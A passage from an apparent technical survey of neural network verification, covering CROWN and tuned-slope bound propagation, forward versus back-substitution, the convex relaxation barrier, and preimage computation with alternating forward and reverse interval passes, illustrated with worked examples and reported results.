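Parallel lines beat CROWN's rule on this example, but CROWN did better in the experiments of Zhang and colleagues. They measured the largest disturbance for which each method could prove that the network still scores an image's correct label above one randomly chosen wrong label. They found it by binary search over the radius, recomputing all bounds at each trial. On an MNIST network with four layers of 1,024 neurons, the average radius per pixel rose from 0.00823 with Fast-Lin to 0.00997 with CROWN. On a seven-layer CIFAR-10 network, it rose from 0.00134 to 0.00169. Across these two networks and three ways of measuring distance, CROWN's average radii were 19% to 26% larger, and its computation took 1.7 to 2.3 times as long. The averages cover 100 test images, excluding those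 the network misclassified.

### Tuning the slopes by gradient ascent

*Fastened CROWN* (2019) contrasts CROWN's fixed rule with choosing the lines by optimisation. In *Fast and Complete* (2020), Xu, Zhang and colleagues optimise the lower slopes directly, a method now often called α-CROWN. For any given slopes, the recursion and the concretisation formula compute a bound by ordinary matrix operations, so the software that computes gradients for training can also compute how the bound changes with each slope. The method moves the slopes a little in the direction that raises the lower bound, resets any slope that has left [0, 1] to the nearer end, and repeats. For an upper bound, it moves the slopes in the direction that lowers the bound.

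The lower bound of d is α₂ − 1 − 2|α₂ − 0.5|, which we maximise over α₂. CROWN's slope of α₂ = 1 gives a bound of −1. Reducing α₂ to 0.75 raises the bound to −0.75, and reducing it again to 0.5 gives the best value, −0.5. Going too far, to α₂ = 0.25, would give −1.25, which is worse than the starting value but still a valid lower bound on d because the slope is still in [0, 1].

Stopping early is safe because every set of slopes tried during the optimization proves a bound, so the verifier can stop when time runs out and keep the best one. Convergence affects only how tight the bound is. Stopping early is not safe with a linear-programming solver that approaches the minimum from above, because its value before it finishes can be larger than the true minimum.

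Wang and colleagues prove that, with fixed intermediate bounds, the best slopes give the same bounds as a linear program over the triangles. On d, both methods give [−0.5, 1.5]. Using a single lower line therefore doesn't loosen the final bounds if its slope is right, and the remaining error comes from relaxing each neuron separately.

Tuning can go further when it also improves the intermediate bounds, which depend on slopes in earlier layers. Suppose the small network has another layer with the single output ReLU(d), whose true maximum is 1. With CROWN's bounds [−1, 2] for d, the upper line is 2(d + 1)/3. The linear program then gives a maximum of 1.5 for d and about 1.67 for the output. With tuned slopes, the bounds for d are [−0.5, 1.5], the upper line is 0.75(d + 0.5), and back-substitution gives a maximum output of 1.5. A linear program cannot tighten the intermediate bounds as it runs,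 because treating l and u as variables would make the constraints nonlinear.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues show the same effect on a larger problem. With slopes from a quick rule, their linear bound was much looser than the linear program's. After they tuned the slopes with gradient steps, their bound became tighter than the linear program's, which still relied on intermediate bounds from the untuned slopes. When they gave the tuned intermediate bounds to a new linear program, it produced a slightly tighter bound than theirs. The advantage over linear programming thus comes from better intermediate bounds. A linear program can use those too, but they report that computing tuned bounds on a graphics processor can be 10 to 100 times faster than solving the program.

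The speed matters most inside branch and bound, which splits a problem into cases and computes new bounds for each. Xu, Zhang and colleagues compared their verifier with an older one that uses linear programs and the same basic rule for choosing splits. On the deepest of their three CIFAR-10 networks, their verifier took an average of 82 seconds per property, compared with 2,855 for the older one, and left 1.6% of properties unsolved after an hour, compared with 54.0%. Part of this gain comes from processing many cases at once on a graphics processor, but in separate tests they found that tuning the slopes was crucial.

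Ideally, each hidden neuron's bounds would have their own slopes, just as the best slopes for d differ from those for s. Wang and colleagues estimate that the number of slopes would then grow with the square of the number of hidden neurons. They instead share slopes among all the neurons of a layer when computing that layer's bounds, so the number of slopes grows with the number of layers times the number of neurons. Sharing may loosen some bounds, but they remain sound. Optimizing the slopes jointly is also a non-convex problem, so gradient ascent may miss the best ones. Later methods tune other variables in the same way, including multipliers for constraints on the output.

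### Activation functions other than ReLU

Back-substitution needs only an upper and a lower line for each activation function on [l, u]. Zhang and colleagues derive these lines for the sigmoid, tanh and arctan functions, whose graphs curve upwards to the left of zero and downwards to the right. If the interval lies to the right of zero, the chord between the curve's endpoints is a lower line, and any tangent within the interval is an upper line. To the left of zero, the chord is the upper line and a tangent is the lower one. If the interval contains zero, the upper line starts at the left endpoint and touches the curve at or to the right of zero. If the point of contact would lie beyond u, the chord is used instead. The lower line mirrors this construction from the right endpoint. The point of contact has no closed formula, so a binary search finds it. In their timings, networks with these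 functions took 16% to 40% longer than ReLU networks with the same layer sizes. Zhang and colleagues also describe using quadratic curves instead of lines, but concretisation then requires solving a quadratic program.

Operations with two inputs, such as the multiplications inside a Transformer, need planes instead of lines as bounds. Xu, Shi and colleagues provide these and extend back-substitution to networks in which a value feeds several later operations. Their program adds up the coefficients passed back from all these operations before replacing the value by its linear bound. This preserves cancellations between different paths through the network.

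### Carrying linear functions forward

A verifier can also propagate linear bounds forward, from the input towards the output. In this forward mode, it bounds every neuron above and below by linear functions of x. At a linear layer, it combines these functions according to the signs of the weights, much as interval propagation combines numbers. At an unstable ReLU, it applies the neuron's upper and lower lines to the functions. It can concretise the functions at any layer to obtain the intermediate bounds needed for the lines of the next ReLUs.

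On the small network, both modes give the same bounds on d when they use the same slopes, because there is only one hidden layer. They can differ when there are more. Xu, Shi and colleagues work through an example with two hidden layers and two inputs, each within 2 of its centre value. Let p and q be the outputs of the first hidden layer. The network's output is then

−2ReLU(4p − 2q) + ReLU(2p + q).

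The neuron with pre-activation 2p + q is active, since p and q are never negative. The other neuron has a pre-activation in [−36, 28], and its upper line is 0.4375(4p − 2q) + 15.75. Back-substitution puts this line into the output and collects terms:

output ≥ (−3.5 + 2)p + (1.75 + 1)q − 31.5 = −1.5p + 2.75q − 31.5.

It only then replaces p by its upper line and q by its lower line, which is zero here. The resulting lower bound is −42.

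Forward mode has already replaced p separately in each of the two neurons. The term −3.5p uses the upper line of p, while 2p uses the lower line, as if p could be large and zero at the same input. The +2 therefore no longer offsets part of the −3.5, so the lower bound falls to −56, the same as with intervals. For the upper bound, both linear modes give 24.29 and intervals give 32.

The same paper compares the modes on a Transformer that classifies the sentiment of sentences with 82.0% accuracy and was trained without regard to verification. When an attacker could replace one word with a synonym, interval propagation proved that the classification would stay correct for 0.6% of the test sentences. Forward linear bounds proved this for 60.6%, and adding back-substitution from the output raised the figure to 65.0%. With six replacements, the figures were 0.6%, 35.0% and 38.7%. On a recurrent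 network also trained without regard to verification, neither linear method could prove any sentence robust to even one replacement.

Forward mode stores one coefficient per input for every neuron, so Xu, Shi and colleagues estimate its computing time as that of an ordinary pass through the network multiplied by the number of inputs. If the intermediate bounds are available, the computing time of back-substitution grows with the number of outputs. An image classifier has thousands of pixels and perhaps ten classes, which favours back-substitution. Forward mode is more attractive for a controller with two state variables, or for a network that generates an image from a few numbers. But if back-substitution must also compute the intermediate bounds, it treats every hidden neuron as an output in turn, and the computing time grows with the number of hidden neurons.

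## Computing the bounds of all hidden layers: order, cost and precision

Back-substitution needs concrete bounds on every earlier layer before it can bound the next one. A forward verifier therefore starts with the first hidden layer, uses its bounds for the second, and continues to the output. It can use a fast method for some layers and a slow one for others. This choice largely determines how long the verifier runs and how much it can prove.

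### One sweep is enough

Let s and d be the pre-activations of a second hidden layer in the small network, followed by a single output:

y = ReLU(s) − ReLU(d).

Since s and d are never negative, y = s − d = 2ReLU(z1), and its range is still [0, 4]. A verifier bounds z1 and z2 from the input interval, then s and d from the bounds on z1 and z2, and finally y from the bounds on all four.

In a forward problem, the bounds of a layer depend only on the input region and the bounds of earlier layers. They must cover every input in the region, whatever values it produces later, so no bound on s, d or y can rule out a value of z1. One sweep from the first layer to the last is therefore enough, and a second sweep with the same lines would return the same bounds.

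An output constraint breaks this property. If we keep only the inputs with y ≥ 2, which are those in [1, 2], z1 can no longer be negative. Its best bounds now depend on later layers. Kotha and colleagues therefore go over the layers repeatedly instead of making a single forward pass.

### From intervals to one program per neuron

Using intervals for every layer takes the least computation. *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (2019) introduced a compromise called CROWN-IBP, which uses intervals for the hidden layers and one back-substitution for the output. This back-substitution carries only one row of coefficients per output.

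In *Towards Evaluating and Training Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (2021), Lyu, Guo and colleagues shorten the back-substitution instead. For every layer already processed, they store linear bounds in terms of the network's input. To bound a new layer, they substitute backwards through at most v layers and then insert the stored bounds. With v = 1, the method closely resembles the forward mode of linear propagation, and they call it linear bound propagation (LBP).

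Full CROWN substitutes all the way back to the input for every neuron. Tuning the slopes repeats this calculation at each gradient step. Some verifiers use even more computation, solving two optimisation problems per hidden neuron, one for each bound. These are linear programs if the verifier relaxes the ReLUs to triangles, or mixed-integer programs if it keeps them exact with 0-or-1 variables.

The table lists the number of layer steps, where one step carries a set of bounds through one layer. K is the number of layers including the output, and T is the number of gradient steps. The count for tuned slopes doesn't include computing the gradients.

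| Method | Neurons with their own back-substitution or programs | Layer steps | Example with K = 10 |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Intervals | none | K | 10 |
| CROWN-IBP | outputs only | 2K − 1 | 19 |
| At most v layers back | all | at most vK | 30 for v = 3 |
| Full CROWN | all | K(K + 1)/2 | 55 |
| Tuned slopes | all | T · K(K + 1)/2 | 1,100 for T = 20 |
| Optimisation programs | all hidden neurons | two programs per neuron | 4,608 programs for 256 neurons per layer |

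Full CROWN takes one step for the first layer, two for the second and K for the last, so the total is quadratic in K, as Salman and colleagues and Lyu and colleagues both report. Kotha and colleagues describe traditional forward verification as linear in depth. This is correct for the number of layers to be bounded, since each is bounded once, and for a single back-substitution when the hidden bounds are already available, but not for the total number of steps in full CROWN.

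The methods also differ in how much computation each layer step takes. An interval step multiplies a weight matrix by two vectors, while a CROWN step multiplies it by a matrix with a row for every neuron being bounded. For ten fully connected layers of 256 neurons each, CROWN needs more than a thousand times as many multiplications as intervals. Graphics processors do these multiplications in parallel, so the difference in running time is much smaller. On an MNIST classifier, Lyu and colleagues measured 0.006 seconds per image for intervals, 0.011 for CROWN-IBP, 0.027 for LBP and 0.25 for full CROWN.

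Memory can become the limit before running time does. CROWN stores coefficients between pairs of layers, so its memory use grows with the product of the two layers' sizes. Lyu and colleagues report that it needed more than 12 gigabytes to verify one CIFAR-10 image on a small four-layer convolutional network. On a larger network, it did not fit on their GPU and took about half an hour per image on a CPU. LBP avoids this memory problem because, like forward mode, it stores only coefficients on the input.

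### What better hidden bounds are worth

The second hidden layer of the small network shows how the bounds on d affect y. The output contains −ReLU(d), so a lower bound on y uses the upper line for ReLU(d). With the interval bounds [−2, 3], that line is 0.6d + 1.2, and back-substitution gives

y ≥ s − 0.6d − 1.2 = 1.6ReLU(z1) + 0.4ReLU(z2) − 1.2.

Both coefficients are positive, and the best lower slope for both neurons is 0, so y is at least −1.2. Using other bounds on d changes only the upper line:

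| Method for the bounds on d | Bounds on d | Lower bound on y |
|---|---:|---:|
| Intervals, also used for y | [−2, 3] | −3 |
| Intervals (CROWN-IBP) | [−2, 3] | −1.2 |
| CROWN | [−1, 2] | −0.67 |
| Tuned slopes or linear programs | [−0.5, 1.5] | −0.375 |
| Mixed-integer programs | [0, 1] | 0 |

From the second row on, the lower bound on y is the negative of the largest gap in the triangle for d. With exact bounds, d is active, so the gap disappears and the result is exact.

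Stopping the back-substitution early loses the improvement in this example. Suppose the verifier stops at s − 0.6d − 1.2 and inserts stored linear bounds for s and d. With lower slopes of 0, these are s ≥ 0 and d ≤ 0.75x + 1.5. This gives y ≥ −0.45x − 2.1, which falls to −3 at x = 2, the same bound as with intervals. Inserting separate bounds for s and d does not account for both containing ReLU(z2).

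The choice of lower slopes can matter more than the choice of method. CROWN's usual rule sets both first-layer slopes to 1. This would change the CROWN-IBP bound to 2x − 0.8 and lower its minimum to −4.8, which is worse than the −3 from plain intervals.

Lyu and colleagues explain when this can happen. Interval propagation is a special case of CROWN that bounds each neuron with two horizontal lines, at ReLU(l) and ReLU(u). For an unstable neuron, these are at 0 and u. A lower line at 0 and the usual sloping upper line are at least as tight as the horizontal lines everywhere on [l, u]. They prove that, with this choice, CROWN-IBP and LBP are never looser than intervals, and full CROWN is never looser than either, but this isn't guaranteed if the lower line has slope 1.

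The choice of lower slope had a large effect on a CIFAR-10 network trained with interval bounds. At a radius of 8/255, intervals left 70.10% of 100 test images unverified. With CROWN's usual slopes, CROWN-IBP left 85.66% unverified and LBP left all of them. With lower slopes of 0, the figures were 70.01% and 70.05%. The gain over intervals was tiny because most neurons in such a network are inactive, and intervals and linear bounds use the same lines for inactive neurons. In an ordinarily trained network, Lyu and colleagues found more than 95% of neurons unstable. The linear methods gave far tighter bounds than intervals there, and CROWN's usual slopes generally did better than slopes of 0.

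### The convex relaxation barrier

Even the best slopes leave d in [−0.5, 1.5], because the triangles bound z1 and z2 separately. Salman and colleagues call the corresponding limit for whole networks the convex relaxation barrier. It applies to every method that replaces each activation separately with a convex set, including intervals, CROWN and tuned slopes. For ReLU networks, none of these methods can give tighter bounds than a linear program over the triangles, if the intermediate bounds also come from such programs.

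Some verifiers work with the dual problem, where they attach a multiplier to each constraint and look for the multipliers that give the highest lower bound. Salman and colleagues prove that this approach has the same limit, even if the dual starts from the exact ReLUs instead of the triangles.

To find out how much this limit matters in practice, they solved the linear programs for every hidden neuron and then for the output. The experiments took more than 22 CPU-years on a cluster of 1,000 nodes. They compared the results with those of a fast method similar to back-substitution and a mixed-integer solver that had up to an hour per problem. The comparison focused on the robust error, which is the share of test images that the network misclassifies either unchanged or after some permitted disturbance.

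One of the MNIST networks had two hidden layers of 100 neurons and was adversarially trained at a radius of 0.05. The fast method proved that its robust error was at most 33.09%, and the linear programs lowered this bound to 23.29%. The mixed-integer solver showed that the true value was between 6.11% and 11.38%, so more than half of the linear-programming bound came from the looseness of the relaxation. For a network of the same size trained with a linear relaxation at a radius of 0.1, the fast method gave a bound of 18.32% and the linear programs gave 17.24%, while the exact robust error was 14.45%.

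On MNIST networks with ordinary or adversarial training, the largest radius that each method could certify was 1.5 to 5 times smaller than the smallest disturbance found by an attack, and the linear programs closed little of this gap. The radii cover only ten images per dataset, and part of the gap may come from attacks that missed smaller disturbances. The mixed-integer results are stronger evidence because they bound the true error from both sides.

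A verifier can get past the barrier by describing several neurons together. In the small network, z2 = z1 + 1, so 0 ≤ ReLU(z2) − ReLU(z1) ≤ 1 for every input. Adding these two inequalities to the triangles gives the exact range of d. Semidefinite programs, which constrain both neuron values and their products, can also capture such relations. According to Salman and colleagues, these programs are tighter than the triangles on some problems and looser on others.

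Branching on the sign of z1 also gives the exact range of d. If z1 ≥ 0, then x ≥ 0, both neurons are active, and back-substitution gives d = 1. If z1 ≤ 0, the first neuron outputs 0, z2 lies in [−1, 1], and intervals are enough to give d in [0, 1]. Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2025) note in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* that intervals become a complete method when the verifier keeps halving the input region wherever the bounds are inconclusive. But the number of pieces can grow exponentially, so tighter bounds before the first split still help.

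### Exact programs over a few layers at a time

The most direct way to tighten a hidden neuron's bounds is to keep the ReLUs before it exact and solve mixed-integer programs for its minimum and maximum. These programs grow with depth and soon take too long to solve. *Bound Tightening using Rolling-Horizon Decomposition for Neural Network Verification* (Zhao, Hijazi and colleagues, 2024) limits each program to a window of a few layers. With a window of two, the bounds for layer 2 are computed from the input, those for layer 3 from the box around layer 1, and those for layer 4 from the box around layer 2. The ReLUs inside the window stay exact, but the box discards relations between neurons.

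The verifier can run the programs for one layer in parallel. It stops each program after 30 seconds, or sooner if the bound already proves that the neuron is active or inactive. Stopping early is safe because a mixed-integer solver keeps a proven bound throughout its search.

Zhao and colleagues tested the method on MNIST networks with 256 neurons per hidden layer. They computed the hidden bounds with each of five methods and passed each set of bounds to the same mixed-integer solver for the final question. Each of the 85 problems had a total time limit of 20 minutes. The table gives averages, except for the number of problems solved.

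| Hidden bounds | Unstable neurons | Width of bounds | Solved | Time for bounds (s) | Total time (s) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Intervals | 633.5 | 2,028.4 | 37 | 3.5 | 712.1 |
| CROWN | 301.6 | 96.2 | 62 | 3.5 | 349.4 |
| Tuned slopes | 269.4 | 53.5 | 61 | 4.9 | 345.7 |
| Programs over all earlier layers | 102.1 | 12.9 | 79 | 121.2 | 202.3 |
| Rolling window | 101.8 | 12.4 | 80 | 90.2 | 154.9 |

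The slower bounds made the final problem easier, which made up for the time spent computing them. With short time limits, though, the faster methods solved more problems. The times also somewhat favour the programs, which ran on 512 processor threads, whereas the faster bounds needed a single graphics processor.

In principle, programs over all earlier layers can't give looser bounds than programs over a window. Their bounds were slightly wider on average, probably because of the 30-second limit, which the larger programs reach more often. They still gave a better linear relaxation of the final problem, with an average lower bound of −0.64, compared with −24.77 for the rolling window.

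The window also has to be long enough. On one difficult problem, a window of two did not settle the sign of any neuron in the third and fourth hidden layers, while a window of three settled almost as many signs as the full programs did. The rolling method solved this problem within five minutes, although no complete verifier in the field's annual competition had solved it.

### Joint constraints for selected neurons

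Zhao and colleagues argue that any method that gets past the barrier has to include the 0-or-1 variables. This seems too strong, since linear constraints on several neurons at once can also get past it, although finding such constraints for the whole network takes a lot of computation.

Shmuel and Katz (2026), in *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, compute joint constraints for only a small set of neurons. They start with ordinary linear bounds with tunable slopes. They then choose neurons using the rules by which branch-and-bound verifiers decide where to split, because these rules select neurons whose separate relaxations are too loose, and those neurons are also the most likely to benefit from a joint constraint. The method derives linear inequalities that involve several of the chosen neurons and their pre-activations, and uses them to tighten the concrete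 bounds. It can repeat the process with the new bounds.

Shmuel and Katz prove that the resulting bounds are sound and never looser than those from the ordinary linear method. They added the method to the verifier Marabou and tested it on robustness problems for fully connected MNIST networks. With the method, Marabou solved 49% more problems than its base version and took 17% less time. They compared only versions of Marabou, so the results don't show how the method would compare with fast verifiers that use graphics processors.

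Their definition of soundness is also relevant to inverse problems. It requires a bound to hold only for those inputs in the region whose outputs meet the verification problem's output condition, which usually describes unsafe behaviour. A bound can therefore be sound even if it fails for other inputs.

### Keeping the shape of a layer's values

The values of a layer rarely fill the box defined by their interval bounds. In the small network, the pairs (z1, z2) form a line segment, but the box around it also contains points such as (2, −1), so intervals allow d to be −2. On the segment, d is at least 0.

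In *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification*, Chiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call the error from enlarging this set geometric loss. They focus on input regions defined by Euclidean distance, where the loss can be especially large. The corners of the box around an n-dimensional ball are √n times as far from the centre as the ball's surface. According to the paper, tuned slopes give the best possible linear bounds over a box, so the remaining loss at that step comes from the box itself.

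An earlier method, SDP-CROWN, intersects the box with an ellipsoid whose axes are parallel to the coordinate axes. It derives its linear bounds from a semidefinite relaxation and then uses ordinary back-substitution. But a weight matrix usually tilts an ellipsoid, so the next layer has to use a larger, untilted one that encloses it. If the tilted ellipsoid is very narrow in some direction, the enclosing one is much wider in that direction.

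The 2026 method keeps the tilted shape by describing a layer's pre-activations as Wx + b, where x lies in the set already computed for the previous layer. For an ellipsoidal input region, this description is exact at the first hidden layer. Errors from earlier layers carry over to later ones. The method also tunes the slopes and constant terms of its linear bounds to fit the new shape.

Using this description directly would require computationally demanding constraints on large, dense matrices. Chiu and colleagues replace them with a simpler condition that is sufficient for a sound bound and that a graphics processor can check efficiently. On five MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks trained without limits on how strongly the output reacts to changes in the input, their method improved verified accuracy over the best earlier methods by 17% to 57.5%, and by 27% to 63.5% with branch and bound.

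## Why forward bounds are valid but loose when the output is restricted

A forward bound holds for every input in the domain, including those in the preimage. But the values a neuron takes on the preimage may fill only a tiny part of its forward interval, and forward propagation cannot find that part.

To show how large the difference can be, Kotha and colleagues require s to lie in [1, 1.02] on the small network. For x ≥ 0, s = 2x + 1, so x can be at most 0.01. For x < 0, the first neuron outputs 0 and the second outputs less than 1, so s is too small. The preimage is therefore [0, 0.01], and since z1 = x, this is also the range of z1 on the preimage. The forward bounds on z1 are [−2, 2], an interval 400 times as wide.

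The exact range of z1 over the domain is [−2, 2], so none of this width comes from a relaxation, and intervals, CROWN, tuned slopes and mixed-integer programs all return the same bounds. A better forward method describes the whole domain more precisely, but the inverse problem concerns only a small part of it.

### What forward propagation leaves out

A robustness problem starts from a small box around one input, but an inverse problem has to start from all permitted inputs, because finding a smaller region is the task. Kotha and colleagues call the resulting bounds "almost vacuous". Wide intervals often contain zero, so many neurons look unstable even if they are stable on the preimage. In the small network, both neurons are unstable on [−2, 2] but active on [0, 0.01], where s is 2x + 1.

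Sometimes it isn't clear how large the domain should be. In *The inverse problem for neural networks*, Forets and Schilling (2023) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute x²/20 on [−20, 20]. They looked for all inputs with outputs between 100 and 105, far above any output in the training data. The network's exact preimage consisted of the intervals [−80.88, −77.35] and [68.46, 71.48], although the true parabola reaches these values where |x| is between 44.72 and 45.83. A forward method finds both intervals only if its starting interval contains them.

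*Scalable Verification of GNN-based Job Schedulers* (2022) points out that the forward calculation also does not use the output constraint. In the small network, the bounds on z1 and z2 are the same whether s must lie in [1, 1.02], must be at least 3 or can take any value. A verifier can add the constraint to a linear program at the end, but the triangles in that program still come from bounds computed without it.

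The inverse problem is also difficult because its objective, cᵀx, is already a function of the input, so back-substitution has nothing to substitute. Concretisation then returns only the edge of the domain, which is −2 for the minimum of x. Kotha and colleagues name the objective's position and the output constraint as the two obstacles to using standard bound propagation directly.

Finally, a single sweep from input to output is no longer enough, because a neuron's best bounds now depend on later layers, as they did under the constraint y ≥ 2. Kotha and colleagues' method, INVPROP, uses the output constraint when bounding each neuron. In their control example, for states ten time steps before a collision, repeated passes reduced the total width of the intervals in the second hidden layer by two orders of magnitude and the volume of the over-approximation by four orders of magnitude.

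With few inputs, a verifier can avoid these problems by cutting the domain into small boxes and bounding each one forward. But Albool and Shoukry (2026), in *BernBRS*, found that this achieved almost nothing on image classifiers. Their domain was a small box around a test image, and they required the score margin of the image's label to exceed its median over the box, so about half of the box satisfied the constraint. Their baseline, CROWN's linear bounds with input splitting, had about as much time as their own method. In 105 of 108 runs, the baseline's over-approximation was still the whole box after a median of 4,095 splits. Its under-approximation had no measurable volume in any run.

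With even splitting, 4,095 splits halve each box only 12 times, and the smallest of these images has 784 pixels. The exact figures may not carry over to ReLU networks, because the networks tested use polynomial activation functions and Albool and Shoukry wrote their own implementation of the baseline for them.

### Constraints on either side of a ReLU

Kotha and colleagues bound z1 in three ways for s in [1, 1.02]. The constraints before the ReLU, x in [−2, 2] and z1 = x, bound z1 to [−2, 2].

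After the ReLU, the constraints are ReLU(z1) + ReLU(z2) ≤ 1.02 and that neither term is negative, so ReLU(z1) ≤ 1.02 and hence z1 ≤ 1.02. They give no lower bound on z1, because the ReLU maps every negative z1 to 0. The resulting interval for z1 is (−∞, 1.02].

Intersecting the two intervals gives [−2, 1.02], still 302 times as wide as the exact answer. To get [0, 0.01], we have to use both sets of constraints together. If z1 were negative, the second neuron would have to supply all of s, so z2 would have to be at least 1, but z2 = z1 + 1 would be less than 1. The equation for z2 comes from before the ReLU and the requirement on s from after it, and neither on its own rules out a negative z1.

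### Why a network cannot simply be run backwards

The missing lower bound in (−∞, 1.02] is an example of a general problem. *Backward Reachability Analysis for Neural Feedback Loops* gives two reasons why most networks have no inverse. ReLU maps all negative values to 0, so an output of 0 leaves infinitely many possible pre-activations. Weight matrices can also be singular or rank-deficient, so different inputs to a layer give the same result. For example, the output layer of the small network adds two numbers, so if s = 1, the hidden outputs could be 1 and 0, 0.5 and 0.5, or any other non-negative pair that adds to 1.

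A set of outputs still has an exact preimage, however, and Forets and Schilling describe how to compute it layer by layer. In the small network, the calculation starts with all non-negative pairs of hidden outputs whose sum lies in [1, 1.02]. Undoing the ReLUs gives three pieces:

- z1 > 0 and z2 > 0, with z1 + z2 in [1, 1.02]
- z1 ≤ 0, with z2 in [1, 1.02]
- z2 ≤ 0, with z1 in [1, 1.02]

Undoing the first layer keeps only the pairs with z2 = z1 + 1. If both are positive, the remaining inputs are 0 < x ≤ 0.01. If z1 ≤ 0, only x = 0 remains. If z2 ≤ 0, no inputs remain, because z1 would have to be both at most −1 and at least 1. Together, the three cases give the interval [0, 0.01] for x.

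The method needs no starting domain, so Forets and Schilling could find the distant preimage of their parabola network. But undoing a layer of n ReLUs can divide each set into 2ⁿ pieces, so the number of pieces can grow exponentially with the total number of neurons. In their experiments with many neurons per layer, most pieces were empty, but there were too many to list.

Replacing the pieces with one box would avoid this growth. But in the small network, two of the three pieces extend to minus infinity. The smallest box around all three is (−∞, 1.02] for both z1 and z2, the same interval the constraints after the ReLU gave for z1. Forets and Schilling note that an unbounded preimage makes an interval approximation useless. To keep the sets bounded, they tested intervals on a network with layers of equal size and leaky ReLUs, which multiply negative values by a small constant instead of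 setting them to 0. The interval method was about 100 times faster than the exact one, but its result was coarser.

### Alternating forward and reverse intervals

With ordinary ReLUs, forward bounds can supply the missing ends of the reverse intervals. A verifier can pass intervals forward, pass the output constraint back, intersect the results and repeat. Researchers in constraint programming developed this approach in the 1990s and called it interval constraint propagation. The well-known HC4 algorithm evaluates an expression forwards and then narrows each of its parts in reverse. Such a procedure is also called a forward-backward contractor.

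Each reverse step solves one equation for one value. Since s is the sum of the two hidden outputs,

ReLU(z1) = s − ReLU(z2),  ReLU(z2) = s − ReLU(z1).

Interval subtraction gives new bounds on each hidden output, and the verifier intersects them with the forward bounds. To undo a ReLU whose output lies in [p, q], the verifier lowers the upper bound of the pre-activation to q if q is smaller. It also raises the lower bound to p if p is positive, and leaves it unchanged if p is 0. Each step removes only values that cannot occur, so no point of the preimage is lost.

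For s in [1, 1.02], the rounds are as follows:

| Round | Forward: ReLU(z1) | Forward: ReLU(z2) | Reverse: ReLU(z1) | Reverse: ReLU(z2) | New interval for x |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | [0, 2] | [0, 3] | [0, 1.02] | [0, 1.02] | [−2, 0.02] |
| 2 | [0, 0.02] | [0, 1.02] | [0, 0.02] | [0.98, 1.02] | [−0.02, 0.02] |
| 3 | [0, 0.02] | [0.98, 1.02] | [0, 0.02] | [0.98, 1.02] | [−0.02, 0.02] |

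In round 1, z2 ≤ 1.02 gives x ≤ 0.02. In round 2, the first neuron can therefore contribute at most 0.02, so the second must contribute at least 0.98, which gives x ≥ −0.02. The bounds don't change in round 3 or any later round.

The final interval is about 75 times narrower than [−2, 1.02], but still four times as wide as the preimage. It shows that the second neuron is active, but the first remains unstable. The passes stop at x = 0.02 because they allow the second neuron to output 1.02 while the first outputs 0. In the real network, the first neuron outputs 0.02 when x = 0.02, so s would be 1.04. The passes stop at x = −0.02 because they allow the second neuron to output 0.98 while the first outputs 0.02, but the first neuron can output 0.02 only when x is positive.

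The same loss that made the interval for d too wide now affects s as well, because the reverse step subtracts one neuron from s and ignores that both depend on the same x. Chabert and Jaulin, in *Hull Consistency Under Monotonicity*, describe several occurrences of one variable as "usually a pitfall for interval-based contractors".

They also prove that the tightest possible box can be found in polynomial time if the functions are monotone in each variable, no matter how often a variable occurs. In this example, s never decreases as x grows, so a verifier could treat the network as one function and search for the smallest x with s ≥ 1 and the largest x with s ≤ 1.02, which gives [0, 0.01]. But most networks are not monotone in every input, and proving that a network is monotone generally requires knowing which neurons can be active.

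Under the constraint s ≥ 3, the first neuron outputs at most 2, so the second must output at least 1, and x must be at least 0. The passes stop at [0, 2], although the preimage is [1, 2]. Both neurons are active on this interval, so a single back-substitution gives s = 2x + 1 and the exact bound x ≥ 1. Linear bounds also do better than intervals in repeated rounds on the harder constraint, because they keep the dependence on x.

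Sebastian Thrun applied alternating forward and backward interval passes to neural networks in 1994, and Forets and Schilling repeated one of his experiments. The network has two inputs between 0 and 1, two hidden sigmoid neurons and one output. The output should be close to 1 only if exactly one input is. In one run, they restricted the first input to a short interval and required an output of at least 0.5. The passes reduced the second input's interval to [0, 0.41] and the output's upper bound from 0.94 to 0.86. In another run, the intervals became empty, which proved that no input satisfied all the constraints. Sigmoids suit this method because they are strictly increasing, so an interval can be passed backward through one by applying the inverse function to both ends.

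### Why reverse bounds weaken in wide layers

These examples have only two hidden neurons. Suppose a layer computes z = Σᵢ wᵢaᵢ + b, and the forward interval for z is [L, U]. If the output constraint requires z ≤ T, the reverse step for neuron k is

wₖaₖ ≤ T − b − (smallest possible sum of all the other terms).

Albool and Shoukry state this step for general layers. The other neurons rarely take the values that make their sum smallest all at once, but the bound has to allow for it. If aₖ lies in [lₖ, uₖ], rearranging the inequality shows that it tightens this interval only when

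T − L < |wₖ|(uₖ − lₖ).

The right-hand side is neuron k's contribution to the width of [L, U]. For a requirement z ≥ T, the left-hand side becomes U − T. If the layer's n neurons contribute equally, the reverse step therefore tightens their bounds only when the constraint forces z into the lowest or highest 1/n of its forward interval.

We can see this by widening the small network without changing what it computes. Replace each hidden neuron by several identical copies and divide their output weights by the number of copies. The output s is the same function of x, but the alternating passes give very different results for s in [1, 1.02]:

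| Copies of each neuron | Final interval for x |
|---:|---:|
| 1 | [−0.02, 0.02] |
| 2 | [−2, 1.04] |
| 3 | [−2, 2] |

With three copies, each copy of the second neuron contributes at most 1 to s. The constraint s ≤ 1.02 allows one copy to contribute 1 and all the others 0, so it doesn't tighten that bound. The lower limit s ≥ 1 doesn't help either, because the other five copies could together contribute 4. A program could detect and merge exact copies, but it can't do this for neurons that are merely similar.

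In a wide layer, a typical constraint is also far from the ends of the forward interval. Take the sum of 100 independent values, each spread evenly over [0, 1]. Its interval is [0, 100], but its standard deviation is only about 2.9, so nearly all sums are close to 50. If we require the sum to be at most 40, fewer than 1 in 3,000 combinations qualify. Yet the reverse step only shows that each value is at most 40, which is weaker than the bound of 1 we already had.

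The reverse pass fails if it tightens no neuron's bounds in the last hidden layer, because it then has nothing to pass to earlier layers. *Scalable Verification of GNN-based Job Schedulers* computes the reverse bounds from a linear encoding of the network, which keeps some relations between neurons that intervals alone would lose. This requires a linear-programming solver, but the verifier can save time by refining only selected neurons.

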